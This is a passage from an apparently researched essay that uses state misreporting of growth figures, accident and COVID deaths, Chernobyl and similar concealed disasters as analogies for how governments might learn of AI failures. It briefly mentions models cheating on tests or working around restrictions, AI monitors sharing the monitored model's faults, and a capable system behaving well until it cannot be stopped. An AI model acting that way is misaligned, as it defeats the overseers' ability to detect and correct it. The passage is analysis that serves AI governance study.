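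Other researchers have looked for distortion in economic statistics. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, told American diplomats in 2007 that growth figures were "man-made" and that he preferred to look at electricity use, rail cargo and bank loans. In *Juking the Stats?*, Wallace (2014) subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported economic growth in 30 Chinese provinces from 2000 to 2009. The gap was about one percentage point wider in years when a province changed its party secretary or governor, when careers were at stake. This is weak evidence, since in most versions of the annual analysis the result meets only the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. Quarterly data, which use electricity production instead, gave a gap of 1.2 to 1.5 points and somewhat firmer results. Wallace could not rule out a real burst of activity in those years, although allowing for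 services and construction made little difference.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP growth in democracies and autocracies with satellite images of lights at night, which governments can hardly falsify. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The study covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and the Becker Friedman Institute's summary puts the exaggeration at about 35%, so an autocracy growing at 2% would report 2.7%. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that autocracies inflate their figures for public investment and government consumption, but not for trade, which other countries can check.

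This is the clearest comparison of regimes, but an inflated statistic does not prove that the ruler is deceived, because he may have ordered it. In the winter of 2008–09, when Chinese electricity production fell sharply, the national government still reported economic growth of 6.8%. Wallace suspects it wanted to keep up confidence. The 35% figure also cannot be applied directly to China. According to CSIS's *Measurement Muddle*, China's official growth figures are much smoother than private estimates, but not radically higher than most of them.

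Accident statistics are a closer parallel to AI safety. In 2004 China gave each province a "death ceiling," a yearly limit on workplace deaths. Officials who exceeded it could be denied promotion. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied the results, which Fisman described in the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, and a suspicious number of provinces finished the year exactly at their limit or just under it. The figures up to the third quarter showed no such clustering, which suggests that officials adjusted the totals at the end of the year. Fisman thinks they probably did this by classifying some deaths in ways that kept them out of the count, not by hiding bodies. He adds that police in Chicago, under pressure to reduce homicides, reportedly reclassified some of them as natural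 deaths.

Officials who can adjust a death count could adjust a count of AI incidents more easily, because someone has to decide what qualifies as an incident. Li could correct a bad growth figure by looking at electricity use, but there is no comparable measure of misalignment. A data center's power use may indicate how large a model its owners are training, but not what goals the model will have.

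These studies give good reason to expect that Chinese officials would leave an AI failure out of their reports if it made them look bad. They give less reason to think that American officials would be more honest, because only Martinez systematically compares authoritarian and democratic governments, and he studies economic growth. In the United States, too, senior NASA managers approved the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger without knowing that engineers at a contractor had advised against launching in the cold, and the shuttle exploded.

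### Ways around the chain

Authoritarian rulers know that subordinates mislead them, and many have built other ways to get information. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov draws on archives from communist Bulgaria and internal documents from China to argue that such regimes learn a good deal from secret police, citizen complaints and confidential bulletins that journalists write for the leadership. Under the Qing dynasty, senior local officials could send the emperor confidential memorials. Miao, Noe and Yan note in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing* (2024) that a writer had to weigh the risk of retaliation against what he could gain by colluding with the people he might report. China today has petition offices, telephone hotlines and complaint apps, and central officials make surprise visits to local governments. Jiang and Wallace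 find in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems* (2017) that formal and informal channels can substitute for each other in China's economic reporting, so a ruler may still be informed when an official channel fails.

Complaints work best when many people know that something is wrong. If a local government seizes land from 500 villagers, and each has a 1% chance of complaining to Beijing, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If only ten engineers know that a model has been sabotaging its tests, and each has the same 1% chance of complaining, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. To raise that to 50%, each engineer would have to be almost seven times as likely to complain as a villager. Engineers may well be less likely to, since their employer could easily work out which of the ten had talked. The same arithmetic applies to an American company, although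 engineers there can also go to a reporter or a member of Congress.

Inspectors are more promising because they do not depend on someone coming forward, but they must understand what they see, and most people who can judge a frontier model work for the developers. They also need a boss who wants to hear bad news. Pan and Chen note that in a few Chinese agencies, including customs and state security, staff answer to the agency above them and not to local leaders. An AI inspectorate built this way would avoid the conflict of interest that Pan and Chen found in the propaganda department. But the statistics bureau is also one of these agencies, so independence from local leaders does not guarantee honest figures.

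Engineers who report a dangerous model to a journalist writing confidential bulletins for the leadership don't risk showing foreign rivals how it works, as they would if they told a newspaper. Surveillance might also help the leadership learn of faults, because worried engineers discuss them with one another before reporting them. But engineers who know that the police read their messages will write fewer of them, which is another example of Wintrobe's dilemma.

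Central inspectors with real expertise might match the mediocre inspector in the earlier example, which would double the ruler's chance of hearing about a failure. The channels that have worked best in China rely on large numbers of angry citizens, so they would probably reveal a hidden fault only after it had done visible damage.

### AI as the ruler's informant

AI may also change how rulers learn about everything else. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI can make a dictator's judgment worse because it learns from data that frightened citizens and self-interested officials have already distorted, and the ruler then acts on its output with more confidence than it deserves. They dispute the common view that China's huge population and weak data protection give it a decisive advantage.

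Pan and Chen's figures show how incomplete reports could mislead an AI system. The prefecture collected 187 complaints of wrongdoing in the six counties with ties to its leaders and 136 in the six without, but the province received 71 and 68, respectively. An AI system trained on what the province received would estimate that the two groups had about the same amount of wrongdoing, although the first had over a third more complaints. Ten more years of such reports would increase its confidence in that error. If the province then divided its inspectors equally between the two groups, they would miss more wrongdoing in the first, and their findings would go into the next round of training. China has suffered from false reports without any AI, most terribly when officials exaggerated grain harvests during the Great Leap Forward, but a skeptical minister may find a computer's forecast harder to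 question than a local official's claim.

The argument is weaker when the data do not come from officials. An AI system trained on satellite images or electricity meter readings would do what Li did in his head, but for every county in China at once. Farrell and his co-authors are therefore right about AI that summarizes officials' reports, but they may be wrong about AI that uses direct measurements.

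Some people hope that an AI could watch the country directly and make the officials in between unnecessary. Some evidence supports this. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu found that posts on the social network Weibo mentioning officials and corruption predicted which officials the central government would later charge. Pan and Chen are skeptical because the province they studied did not use complaints that anyone could read online. They conclude that large amounts of data do not make a ruler all-knowing.

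Their evidence dates from 2014, when reading the internet took a lot of labor. Qin and her co-authors estimated that finding the strikes mentioned in three years of Weibo posts would take a person 2,080 hours. Language models can now do such work at very little cost, so a lack of staff no longer explains much, though a lack of interest still might. Pan and Chen write that an official who suspects his subordinates of hiding something may choose not to look, so that he can claim innocence if a scandal breaks.

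For an AI failure, the equivalent would be a monitoring system that reads a developer's logs and alerts Beijing directly, bypassing the five nervous people in the chain. Its value depends on how independent it is. The 66% in the earlier example assumed that the second channel was as likely to catch the failures that the chain hid as those it reported. If the monitor caught every failure that the chain would have reported anyway, and only enough others to reach 50%, the ruler would learn of only 50% in total. This could easily happen if the developer's own engineers chose what counted as an alarm, and could also happen if the monitor was a version of the model it was monitoring, with the same faults. American developers also use AI to monitor AI, and their alerts go first to the company, which then decides whom to tell.

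## Regime type and disaster deaths across countries

If frightened officials hide dangers from an autocrat, more people should die under autocracies when something goes wrong. Researchers have looked for this difference in famines, natural disasters, the COVID-19 pandemic and coal mining. Comparing many cases guards against picking only the accidents that suit an argument. But none of these disasters involved AI, so their relevance to AI depends on why more people die under some governments than others.

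### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever taken place "in a functioning democracy," rich or poor. Sen reasoned that a government can usually prevent a famine if it acts early, and that voters and a free press punish it if it doesn't. Ministers also learn from newspapers where people are going hungry. By Sen's account, India has had no famine since independence in 1947, while tens of millions of people starved in China between 1959 and 1961.

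Critics have looked for exceptions. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) objects that Kenya, the only African country to have avoided famine entirely since independence, had not been a democracy. In *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (2008), Rubin describes a famine in a country with competing parties, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food. He blames Malawi's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on. In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), he extends the criticism to other democracies, including India during the 1966 food crisis in Bihar.

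Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* counts four African famines since 2000, in Ethiopia, Malawi, Niger and Somalia. Somalia barely had a government and Ethiopia was not a democracy, so only Malawi and Niger count against Sen's claim that functioning democracies do not have famines. Brookings replies that most African democracies are still consolidating. That may be true, but if any famine is taken as proof that a democracy was not yet functioning, no evidence could refute the claim. The exceptions are also small, with estimates of the deaths in Malawi running from several hundred to several thousand.

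Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, explain why an elected government might let people starve. Relief costs money, and people who are not hungry pay for it through higher taxes or food prices. Suppose that every starving citizen turns against a government that does nothing, while one in ten of the others turns against a government that pays for relief. If s is the share of people who are starving, the government gains by acting when

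s > 0.1 × (1 − s),

which means when more than 9% are starving. Now suppose an autocrat needs the support of only one in five of the starving. He gains by acting when 0.2 × s is greater than 0.1 × (1 − s), so he waits until a third of the population is starving. These numbers are invented, but they show why famines could occur in democracies and still be worse in autocracies. The cross-country tests disagree. Plümper and Neumayer found democracies more effective at limiting famine deaths, and Rubin later found little evidence of it.

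The autocrat in this example waits because most of the victims cannot hurt him. He would not have that reason to wait in a loss of control, because he and his supporters would be among the victims. If he believed the warning, he would have as much reason to act on it as a president would.

Sen's point about newspapers applies better to AI, but it has a limit that Sen himself noticed. He and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's everyday death rate was enough above China's to cause as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's famine had. Indian newspapers and voters reacted to famine but tolerated ordinary hunger, which killed more people over time without becoming a crisis. A free press may be similarly slow to notice a fault in an AI system that has not yet done anything dramatic.

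### Earthquakes, storms and floods

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones, but far fewer people died in them. Kahn calculated that in a country of 100 million people, a rise in average income from $2,000 to $14,000 a year would prevent about 760 deaths annually. Democracies also had fewer deaths, but most democracies are rich, so a comparison that ignores income would overstate the effect of democracy.

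Earthquakes make a cleaner test because no government influences when they strike. *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper, 2011) found more earthquake deaths in corrupt countries and in autocracies whose ruling parties were less institutionalized, meaning that they had fewer settled rules and offices independent of any one leader. An earlier version of the paper covered 1960 to 2005 and found that young democracies did worse than old ones. These results put China among the safer autocracies, since the Communist Party is highly institutionalized, although it would lose that advantage if Xi's rule became fully personalist. Even so, almost 90,000 people died in the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, thousands of them children in badly built schools.

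Plümper and Neumayer (2011), in *Earthquake Mortality and Damage*, argue that the type of government matters because autocrats care mainly about a small elite, whose houses usually withstand the tremors. As with famine, this would not apply to an AI that nobody controlled, since the elite would have no protection from it. They also argue that where inspectors take bribes, strict building codes simply give them more chances to collect bribes. This would apply to AI, since a developer could bribe its way past a safety inspection as a builder does.

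The most detailed of these studies suggests that democracy helps only where the state works well. *Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016) compared the average number of people affected per disaster in 125 countries. Each country had a score from 0 to 10 for democracy, which included how equally it shares power and services. It had another score for institutional quality, which combined low corruption, the rule of law and a competent bureaucracy.

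Before any adjustment, each extra point on the democracy scale was associated with about 36% fewer people affected. (The working paper gives 56.5% because it omits a minus sign in the conversion.) After adjustment for income, institutional quality, population and the frequency of disasters, the difference shrank to about 13% and was only marginally statistically significant. In the same analysis, doubling a country's income was associated with 39% fewer people affected.

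Ahlbom and Povitkina then let the effect of democracy vary with institutional quality, Q. One more point of democracy changes the natural logarithm of the number affected by

0.471 − 0.106 × Q.

The effect of democracy is about 0.26 at Q = 2, which means 30% more people affected, and about −0.38 at Q = 8, which means 31% fewer. The increase is statistically clear only when Q is below 3, roughly the level of Bangladesh, and the decrease only when Q is above 6, roughly the level of Poland. About 30% of the sample falls in these two ranges. For the rest, democracy made no clear difference.

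In the least democratic countries, higher institutional quality was associated with more people affected by disasters, which surprised Ahlbom and Povitkina. The finding is relevant to China, which scores above average on institutional quality and below average on democracy. Their main democracy index has no figures for Singapore or Qatar, two of the best-run autocracies, but a second index that covers such countries gave a similar interaction between democracy and institutional quality.

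The study has two larger problems. It counts people who needed urgent help, not deaths, so a government that moves a million people into shelters before a storm may look worse than one that leaves them at home. The result also comes entirely from differences between countries. When a country became more democratic, the number of people affected did not measurably change. Ahlbom and Povitkina point out that institutions change slowly and that shelters outlast the governments that built them. Another possible explanation is that something else about stable, egalitarian democracies protects their people.

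More recent evidence, from floods between 2000 and 2018, is more favorable to democracy. *Political development predicts reduced human cost of flooding* finds that democracy, good institutions and peace each predict less harm to people, and that deaths rise especially sharply where peace breaks down. Of these three factors, only the lack of democracy is an obvious disadvantage for a country like China, which is at peace and fairly well administered.

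### COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, autocracies reported fewer COVID-19 deaths per person than democracies. Some researchers concluded that autocracies were better at fighting the virus, while others doubted the figures. Excess mortality is the number of deaths from any cause minus the number expected in a normal year. It can be used to check the reported deaths because it does not depend on which cause of death doctors record.

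Suppose 10,000 people usually die in a country each month. In one month of the pandemic 13,000 die, and the government attributes 1,000 of those deaths to COVID-19. Excess mortality is 3,000, which is 2,000 more than the official COVID-19 toll. If autocracies protected people better, both figures should be low, but if they hid deaths, only the official toll should be low and the gap between the two should be wide.

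A wide gap between excess deaths and reported Covid-19 deaths can arise without deceit, because overcrowded hospitals cause deaths from other diseases and poor countries do little testing. Lockdowns also prevented many deaths from influenza, which narrows the gap. *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) therefore adjusts for age, income, vaccination, reported infections, the strictness of restrictions and government effectiveness. It uses monthly data from March 2020 to December 2021 for 93 countries that publish total deaths.

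A country at the top of the liberal democracy scale would report 4.5 more COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people each month than one at the bottom, but have 10.7 fewer excess deaths. The gap between its excess and reported deaths would therefore be 15.1 per 100,000 smaller. No real country is at either end of the scale, and the gap differs by 12.7 between the most and least democratic countries in the sample. In a country of 50 million people, that difference would mean 6,350 more deaths a month missing from the official figures.

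The result for the gap is statistically strong. The result for excess mortality is marginal, and it disappears when the sample grows to 158 countries by including those whose total deaths the World Health Organization had to estimate. Adjusting for reported infections may also exaggerate excess mortality in autocracies, because a government that hides deaths may hide infections too, which makes its excess deaths look unusually high for the size of its outbreak. The study therefore gives good evidence that autocracies underreported deaths, but much weaker evidence that they had more deaths.

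Misreporting was common in democracies as well. In *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, Karlinsky and Shayo (2026) estimate that 45% to 55% of governments in 134 countries misreported COVID-19 deaths. Together these 134 countries reported 5.08 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the real number was about 12.47 million. Misreporting was worse in countries with few checks on the government or a communist past, but also in countries that held elections during the pandemic. Karlinsky and Shayo do not claim to have shown what caused it, and they note in Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions* that some health services may simply have been reluctant to record a death as COVID-19 unless they were certain.

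The misreporting badly distorted comparisons between countries. *Gaps Between Official and Excess COVID-19 Mortality Measures* (Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues, 2022) sorted countries into four equal groups by official deaths, then again by excess deaths. Three-fifths of the countries changed groups, compared with the roughly three-quarters that would have if the two rankings were unrelated.

China does not fit the average. Neumayer and Plümper accept that it had very few deaths up to the end of 2021, as did New Zealand and Australia. A year later it abandoned its strict controls, and officials reported about 60,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) uses university obituaries and internet searches to estimate 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and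 over, with a range from 0.7 to 4.4 million. China therefore seems to have greatly underreported its deaths. It may still have protected its people better than the United States did, because 1.87 million is about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, and the United States had officially recorded about 330 per 100,000 by then.

As with inflated growth figures, none of these studies can show whether a ruler was deceived or ordered the false numbers himself. *Encouraged to Cheat*, a study of Russia's regions, examines federal incentives and regional officials' career concerns as possible causes of underreporting. If those officials hid deaths to protect their careers, they may have deceived the federal government as well as the public. Deception of that kind would be much more dangerous for AI safety than propaganda aimed at the public.

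### China's coal mines

China's coal mines are the best evidence that an authoritarian state can learn to prevent accidents. According to official figures, 6,995 miners died in 2002 and 333 in 2018, a fall of 95%, while output more than doubled. Deaths per million tons of coal fell from 4.94 to 0.093.

Underreporting can hardly explain such a large fall, although the death ceilings described earlier gave local officials reasons to underreport. Even if officials had counted every death in 2002 and hidden half of them in 2018, deaths would still have dropped by about 90%. They probably missed some deaths in 2002 as well, which would make the real improvement larger.

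Collusion contributed to the earlier death rate. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, Jia and Nie (2017) argue that local officials let mining companies use dangerous but profitable methods when both could gain from it. Their 2011 working paper tests this with data from 1995 to 2005, comparing provincial death rates from 1998 to 2000, when the central government had handed supervision of the mines to the provinces, with rates in the years just before and after. Death rates were higher under provincial supervision. Jia and Nie also expected a larger effect where regulators could collude more easily, and fewer deaths where the media were more likely to expose an accident.

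These are correlations from a short period when much else changed in Chinese mining, including the closure of thousands of small mines, so they cannot explain the whole fall. But they strengthen the case for AI inspectors who answer to Beijing rather than to a city that has invested in the developer.

After several years of progress, China's coal mines were still far more dangerous than those in the United States. By Jia and Nie's figures, 3,598 Chinese miners died in 2007, when China produced 41% of the world's coal. The United States produced 18% and lost 34 miners, so China had about 46 times as many deaths per ton. The form of government does not explain all of this difference. More than 3,200 coal miners died in the United States in 1907, when it was already a democracy, at least for white men. Both countries made their mines much safer as they became richer and bought better machinery.

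### Frequent accidents and rare catastrophes

When thousands of miners die each year, a mining ministry can see which mines have the most deaths, try a remedy and check the next year's figures. The earthquake studies also show that experience matters. Keefer and colleagues found that earthquakes of equal strength kill fewer people in countries where earthquakes are common. Spain and Japan are both democracies, but Plümper and Neumayer write that an earthquake would kill many more people in Spain, where few politicians have given earthquakes any thought.

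Cyclone deaths in Bangladesh fell under several kinds of government. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in 1970, under Pakistani military rule. Another killed about 138,000 in 1991, soon after an election. A storm of similar strength killed about 3,400 in 2007, under an unelected caretaker government backed by the army. The toll was lower because the country had built shelters and a warning system. PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* also describes Bangladesh as a success.

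Nobody has experienced a loss of control over AI, so every government is closer to Spain's position on earthquakes than to Japan's. The advantage democracies show in the earthquake studies is probably weaker here, because it comes largely from voters who know the danger and demand protection. Voters have seldom demanded protection from something that has never happened.

Averages across countries are also weak evidence about the worst cases. Suppose there had been ten catastrophes, each equally likely to occur in an autocracy or a democracy. By chance, at least six would occur in autocracies 38% of the time, and at least eight about 5% of the time. Even finding eight of the ten in autocracies would therefore be only modest evidence that autocracies are more dangerous.

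Some of the methods also give extreme events little weight. Ahlbom and Povitkina use the logarithm of the number of people affected, so an increase from 1 million to 10 million counts the same as an increase from 10 to 100. They also include only years in which a disaster affected somebody, which leaves out any year in which a government prevented all harm. This omission matters for AI because a state would have to prevent the first disaster.

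Neumayer, Plümper and Barthel (2014), in *Political economy of natural disaster damage*, explain why the worst disasters can differ from the rest. The two costliest natural disasters on record at the time were Hurricane Katrina and the 2011 Japanese earthquake and tsunami. Both struck rich democracies whose precautions failed. People who trust a dam build more downstream of it, so they lose more when it breaks. Similarly, a government that trusted its AI safety tests would let AI run more of the economy and the army, so a fault that the tests missed would do more damage. A well-run state, democratic or not, might have fewer accidents but still be exposed to a larger one.

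Developers already catch models cheating on tests or working around restrictions, and a state could learn from these small failures. China could count them and punish companies for them, as it did with mine deaths. Its coal mines are an encouraging precedent if a loss of control would grow out of faults that first appear in minor forms. But a capable system might behave well until nobody can stop it, in which case there would be no earlier accidents to count.

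## Chernobyl and other concealed accidents

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Other reactors of the same type had already shown the faults that destroyed it, and some Soviet engineers understood them. Drexel and Kelley begin their Foreign Affairs essay with Chernobyl. Records made public since the accident support only part of the common view that it is the clearest case of a disaster that happened because a dictatorship hid bad news.

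### An emergency button that sped up the reaction

The most detailed technical account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. In it, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) corrected their first report and reprinted two Soviet investigations.

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons that split more atoms. Operators slow this chain reaction by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material into the core. The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to sustain the reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when it boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil more water.

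The control rods also had a fault. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when operators pulled a rod all the way out, 1.25 meters of water remained beneath the graphite. When the rod was lowered again, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up until the absorbing part arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The fault did little harm if enough rods were already partly inserted, but with the equivalent of only seven rods in the core, pressing the emergency button strengthened the reaction for the first eight seconds. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods, and by a later calculation the core had eight shortly before the explosion.

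### Who knew before 1986

On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, released radioactive material. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel, although a commission of the responsible ministry understood that the design was at fault. The reactor's scientific advisers at the Kurchatov Institute wanted a faster shutdown system. Nobody told the managers of other RBMK plants the real cause, so the staff at Chernobyl could not learn from the accident.

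In late 1983, engineers measured the rod effect directly while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. This time the chief design engineer informed the other plants. He promised to change the rods and proposed that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of them, a limit that would still have allowed dangerous arrangements. He did not change the rods, the plants did not adopt the limit, and everyone apparently forgot the matter. According to the IAEA, many of those involved believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

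The operators knew about the 15-rod rule but thought its purpose was to keep power even across the core. They also had no convenient way to check it, because the equipment that calculated the figure was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

Other bad news reached the top of the state. In February 1979 the KGB (1979) warned the party's Central Committee about construction defects at Chernobyl, including foundation pillars up to 150 millimeters out of line. The committee filed the report. More warnings about the plant followed from 1983 to 1985, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kremlin knew Chernobyl was an accident waiting to happen* (2021). A ruler might use the secret police as a separate channel to get around his ministries, and in this case the channel worked. But LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026) points out that the KGB reported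 to the party, and not to the ministry or to specialists. The reports therefore went to people who were poorly placed to judge them.

### Secrecy, design and haste

Secrecy explains why Chernobyl's staff did not know the truth about Leningrad, but not the inaction after 1983, when the designers had described the danger to the plants in writing. Fear may have contributed. The historian David Marples, quoted in Russian Life (2016), writes that scientists found more than thirty flaws in the RBMK in the early 1970s, and that at least one official lost his job for drawing attention to them.

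Cost was one reason for the design. American Scientist's *Anatomy of a Meltdown* (2018), a review of Serhii Plokhy's history of the disaster, notes that combining graphite with ordinary water saved money by allowing the reactor to run on natural uranium. Unit 4 also had no containment building to hold in radioactive material, although Western designers had adopted containment in the 1960s and 1970s.

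Haste contributed to the fatal test. If the plant lost outside power, its turbine was supposed to keep driving the cooling pumps as it slowed down. Engineers should have tested this before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983, but they were still trying to make it work in 1986. On the night of the test, the reactor's power fell almost to zero. The operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it, and began the test at 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. Nobody knows for certain what set off the power surge, but the IAEA's advisers think reinserting the rods was probably decisive.

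Telling the operators about Leningrad might not have been enough, since the reactor had several faults that could have caused a similar accident. The IAEA's advisers considered independent review more important. The Soviet regulator was not independent enough to resist pressure for production, and they think a competent outside review would have found the defects and made the accident much less likely.

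### How the truth came out

The standard story fits what happened after the explosion much better. Plokhy describes officials arguing over whether to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat. The cost of an evacuation would ruin the career of whoever ordered it if the scientists were wrong about the danger. The evacuation began after 36 hours. By then radioactive dust had reached Sweden, 900 miles away, and it was the Swedes who alerted the world on April 28. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not address the nation for 18 days. Plokhy says in WhoWhatWhy's *Chernobyl* (2018) that Gorbachev spent a third of the speech attacking Western critics.

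But Gorbachev soon learned the main cause. Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, published the record of a Politburo meeting on July 3, 1986, at which the head of the official investigation called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous" by design. The next month, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were mostly to blame, and left out the flaw in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible, and Western nuclear professionals, who had to reassure their own public, endorsed it too, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Soviet experts did not acknowledge the rod flaw abroad until 1987, after foreign analysts had raised it.

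The government lied about the accident but still learned from it. At home, a court convicted the plant's managers while engineers quietly repaired the other reactors. Less than six weeks after the explosion, they announced the main safety measures, many of which had been proposed years earlier. They added absorbers to the cores, redesigned the control rods and later installed a separate set of emergency rods that could act in 2.5 seconds.

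### Kyshtym, Banqiao and Sverdlovsk

In September 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, an accident now known as the Kyshtym disaster. IFRF's *Lessons and doubts from the Chernobyl disaster* gives the release as 20 million curies of radiation, compared with Plokhy's figure of 50 million for Chernobyl. The authorities moved about 10,000 people and erased 23 villages. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had known of an accident since about 1960 but said nothing in public. The Soviet government admitted the accident only in 1989.

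In August 1975, extreme rain from a typhoon burst the Banqiao dam and about 60 others in the Chinese province of Henan. Estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to more than 200,000. Chen Xing, a hydrologist, had warned in the 1950s that the region's reservoirs could not release enough floodwater, and lost his position. The government kept the death toll secret until 2005, although some figures had appeared in specialist publications by the late 1980s. But soon after the disaster, Chinese engineers raised the standards for the floods that dams must withstand.

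In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed infected meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples. As late as 1988, Soviet doctors were still blaming meat in presentations to American scientists, some of whom believed them. Boris Yeltsin, the party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. American and Russian researchers then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. During the cover-up, the Soviet biological weapons program continued and moved its anthrax production to Kazakhstan.

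### SARS and Wuhan

The lung disease SARS appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The province did not announce the outbreak until February 2003. In April the health minister said the disease was under control, but Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told foreign reporters that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the minister admitted. The government then dismissed the minister and the city's mayor and raised Beijing's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339 in a day.

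China's leaders concluded that local officials had withheld information from them. In 2004 they introduced an online system that let hospitals report infectious diseases directly to the national disease-control center, so that no mayor or governor could delay the reports. Drexel and Kelley's Foreign Affairs essay puts the investment in such measures at $850 million.

In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan were treating patients with an unknown pneumonia but did not enter the cases in the national disease-reporting system, because local health officials wanted to review them first. The disease control center in Beijing learned of the outbreak at the end of the month, when someone leaked two internal notices online. The system had no technical fault, but the doctors who were supposed to use it worked for institutions that depended on the city.

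Central officials then concealed information themselves. On January 14, China's health minister privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The government waited until January 20 to tell the public that the virus was spreading between people. By then, seven million people had left Wuhan, according to Drexel and Kelley. The first delay occurred because Beijing lacked information, but better reporting would not have prevented this one, because central officials already knew the outbreak was serious.

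### The same questions for democracies

The closest match to Kyshtym is the accident at Windscale, where a reactor making plutonium for British bombs caught fire on October 10, 1957, eleven days after the explosion in the Urals. The public knew within days, and the government banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to share its nuclear secrets, so he withheld the full inquiry report and published a version that emphasized the staff's errors of judgment. The full report stayed secret until 1988.

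The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, followed a similar incident at another plant, as Chernobyl followed the accident at Leningrad. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake could be disastrous at another plant, but the company did not send out new instructions. At Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck and operators made the same mistake. More than 100 alarms went off, but nobody had installed the one signal that would have shown that the valve was open, as Publishers Weekly's *Atoms and Ashes* recounts. A presidential commission exposed the missed warning within seven months, and the industry set up an institute to share information about faults. These lessons were also available to Soviet engineers,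 but the IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on them.

Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Their objections became public within a month of the explosion. NASA redesigned the joints, but it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after managers had again grown used to a known fault.

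In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that a tsunami of over 15 meters could hit its Fukushima plant, which it had prepared for waves of less than 6 meters. It gave the regulator this estimate on March 7, 2011, four days before a tsunami of about that height struck. The public learned of the estimate in August. TEPCO took two months to admit that fuel had melted, and later acknowledged that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown."

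Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, and most pilots learned of it only after a crash in October 2018. American regulators then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but they let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second crash in March 2019 brought the total death toll to 346. China grounded the plane the next day, two days before the United States did.

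| Accident | Who knew | From accident to disclosure | What forced the facts out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Soviet leaders, the CIA | 32 years | An exile, then Gorbachev's reforms | Some emergency planning |
| Banqiao, 1975 | Engineers, officials | About 30 years for the official toll | Chinese specialists, declassification | Stricter dam standards |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Army, KGB, party officials | 13 years | Soviet collapse, hidden autopsy notes | Production moved elsewhere |
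| Chernobyl, 1986 | Designers, ministry | 2 days for the accident, 17 months for the rods | Swedish detectors, foreign analysts | Reactors modified |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Local and national officials | 3 months for the outbreak, 5 for its extent | Rumors, a military surgeon | Direct reporting system |
| Wuhan, 2019–20 | Doctors, local and then national officials | About 3 weeks from the first announcement to the warning of human spread | Leaks, cases abroad | New disease-control agency |
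| Windscale, 1957 | Managers, prime minister | Days for the fire, 30 years for the full report | Milk ban, archive rules | Both reactors closed |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Manufacturer's engineers | Hours for the accident, 7 months for the missed warning | Presidential commission | Shared fault reports |
| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers, some managers | Under 1 month | Press, presidential commission | Seals redesigned |
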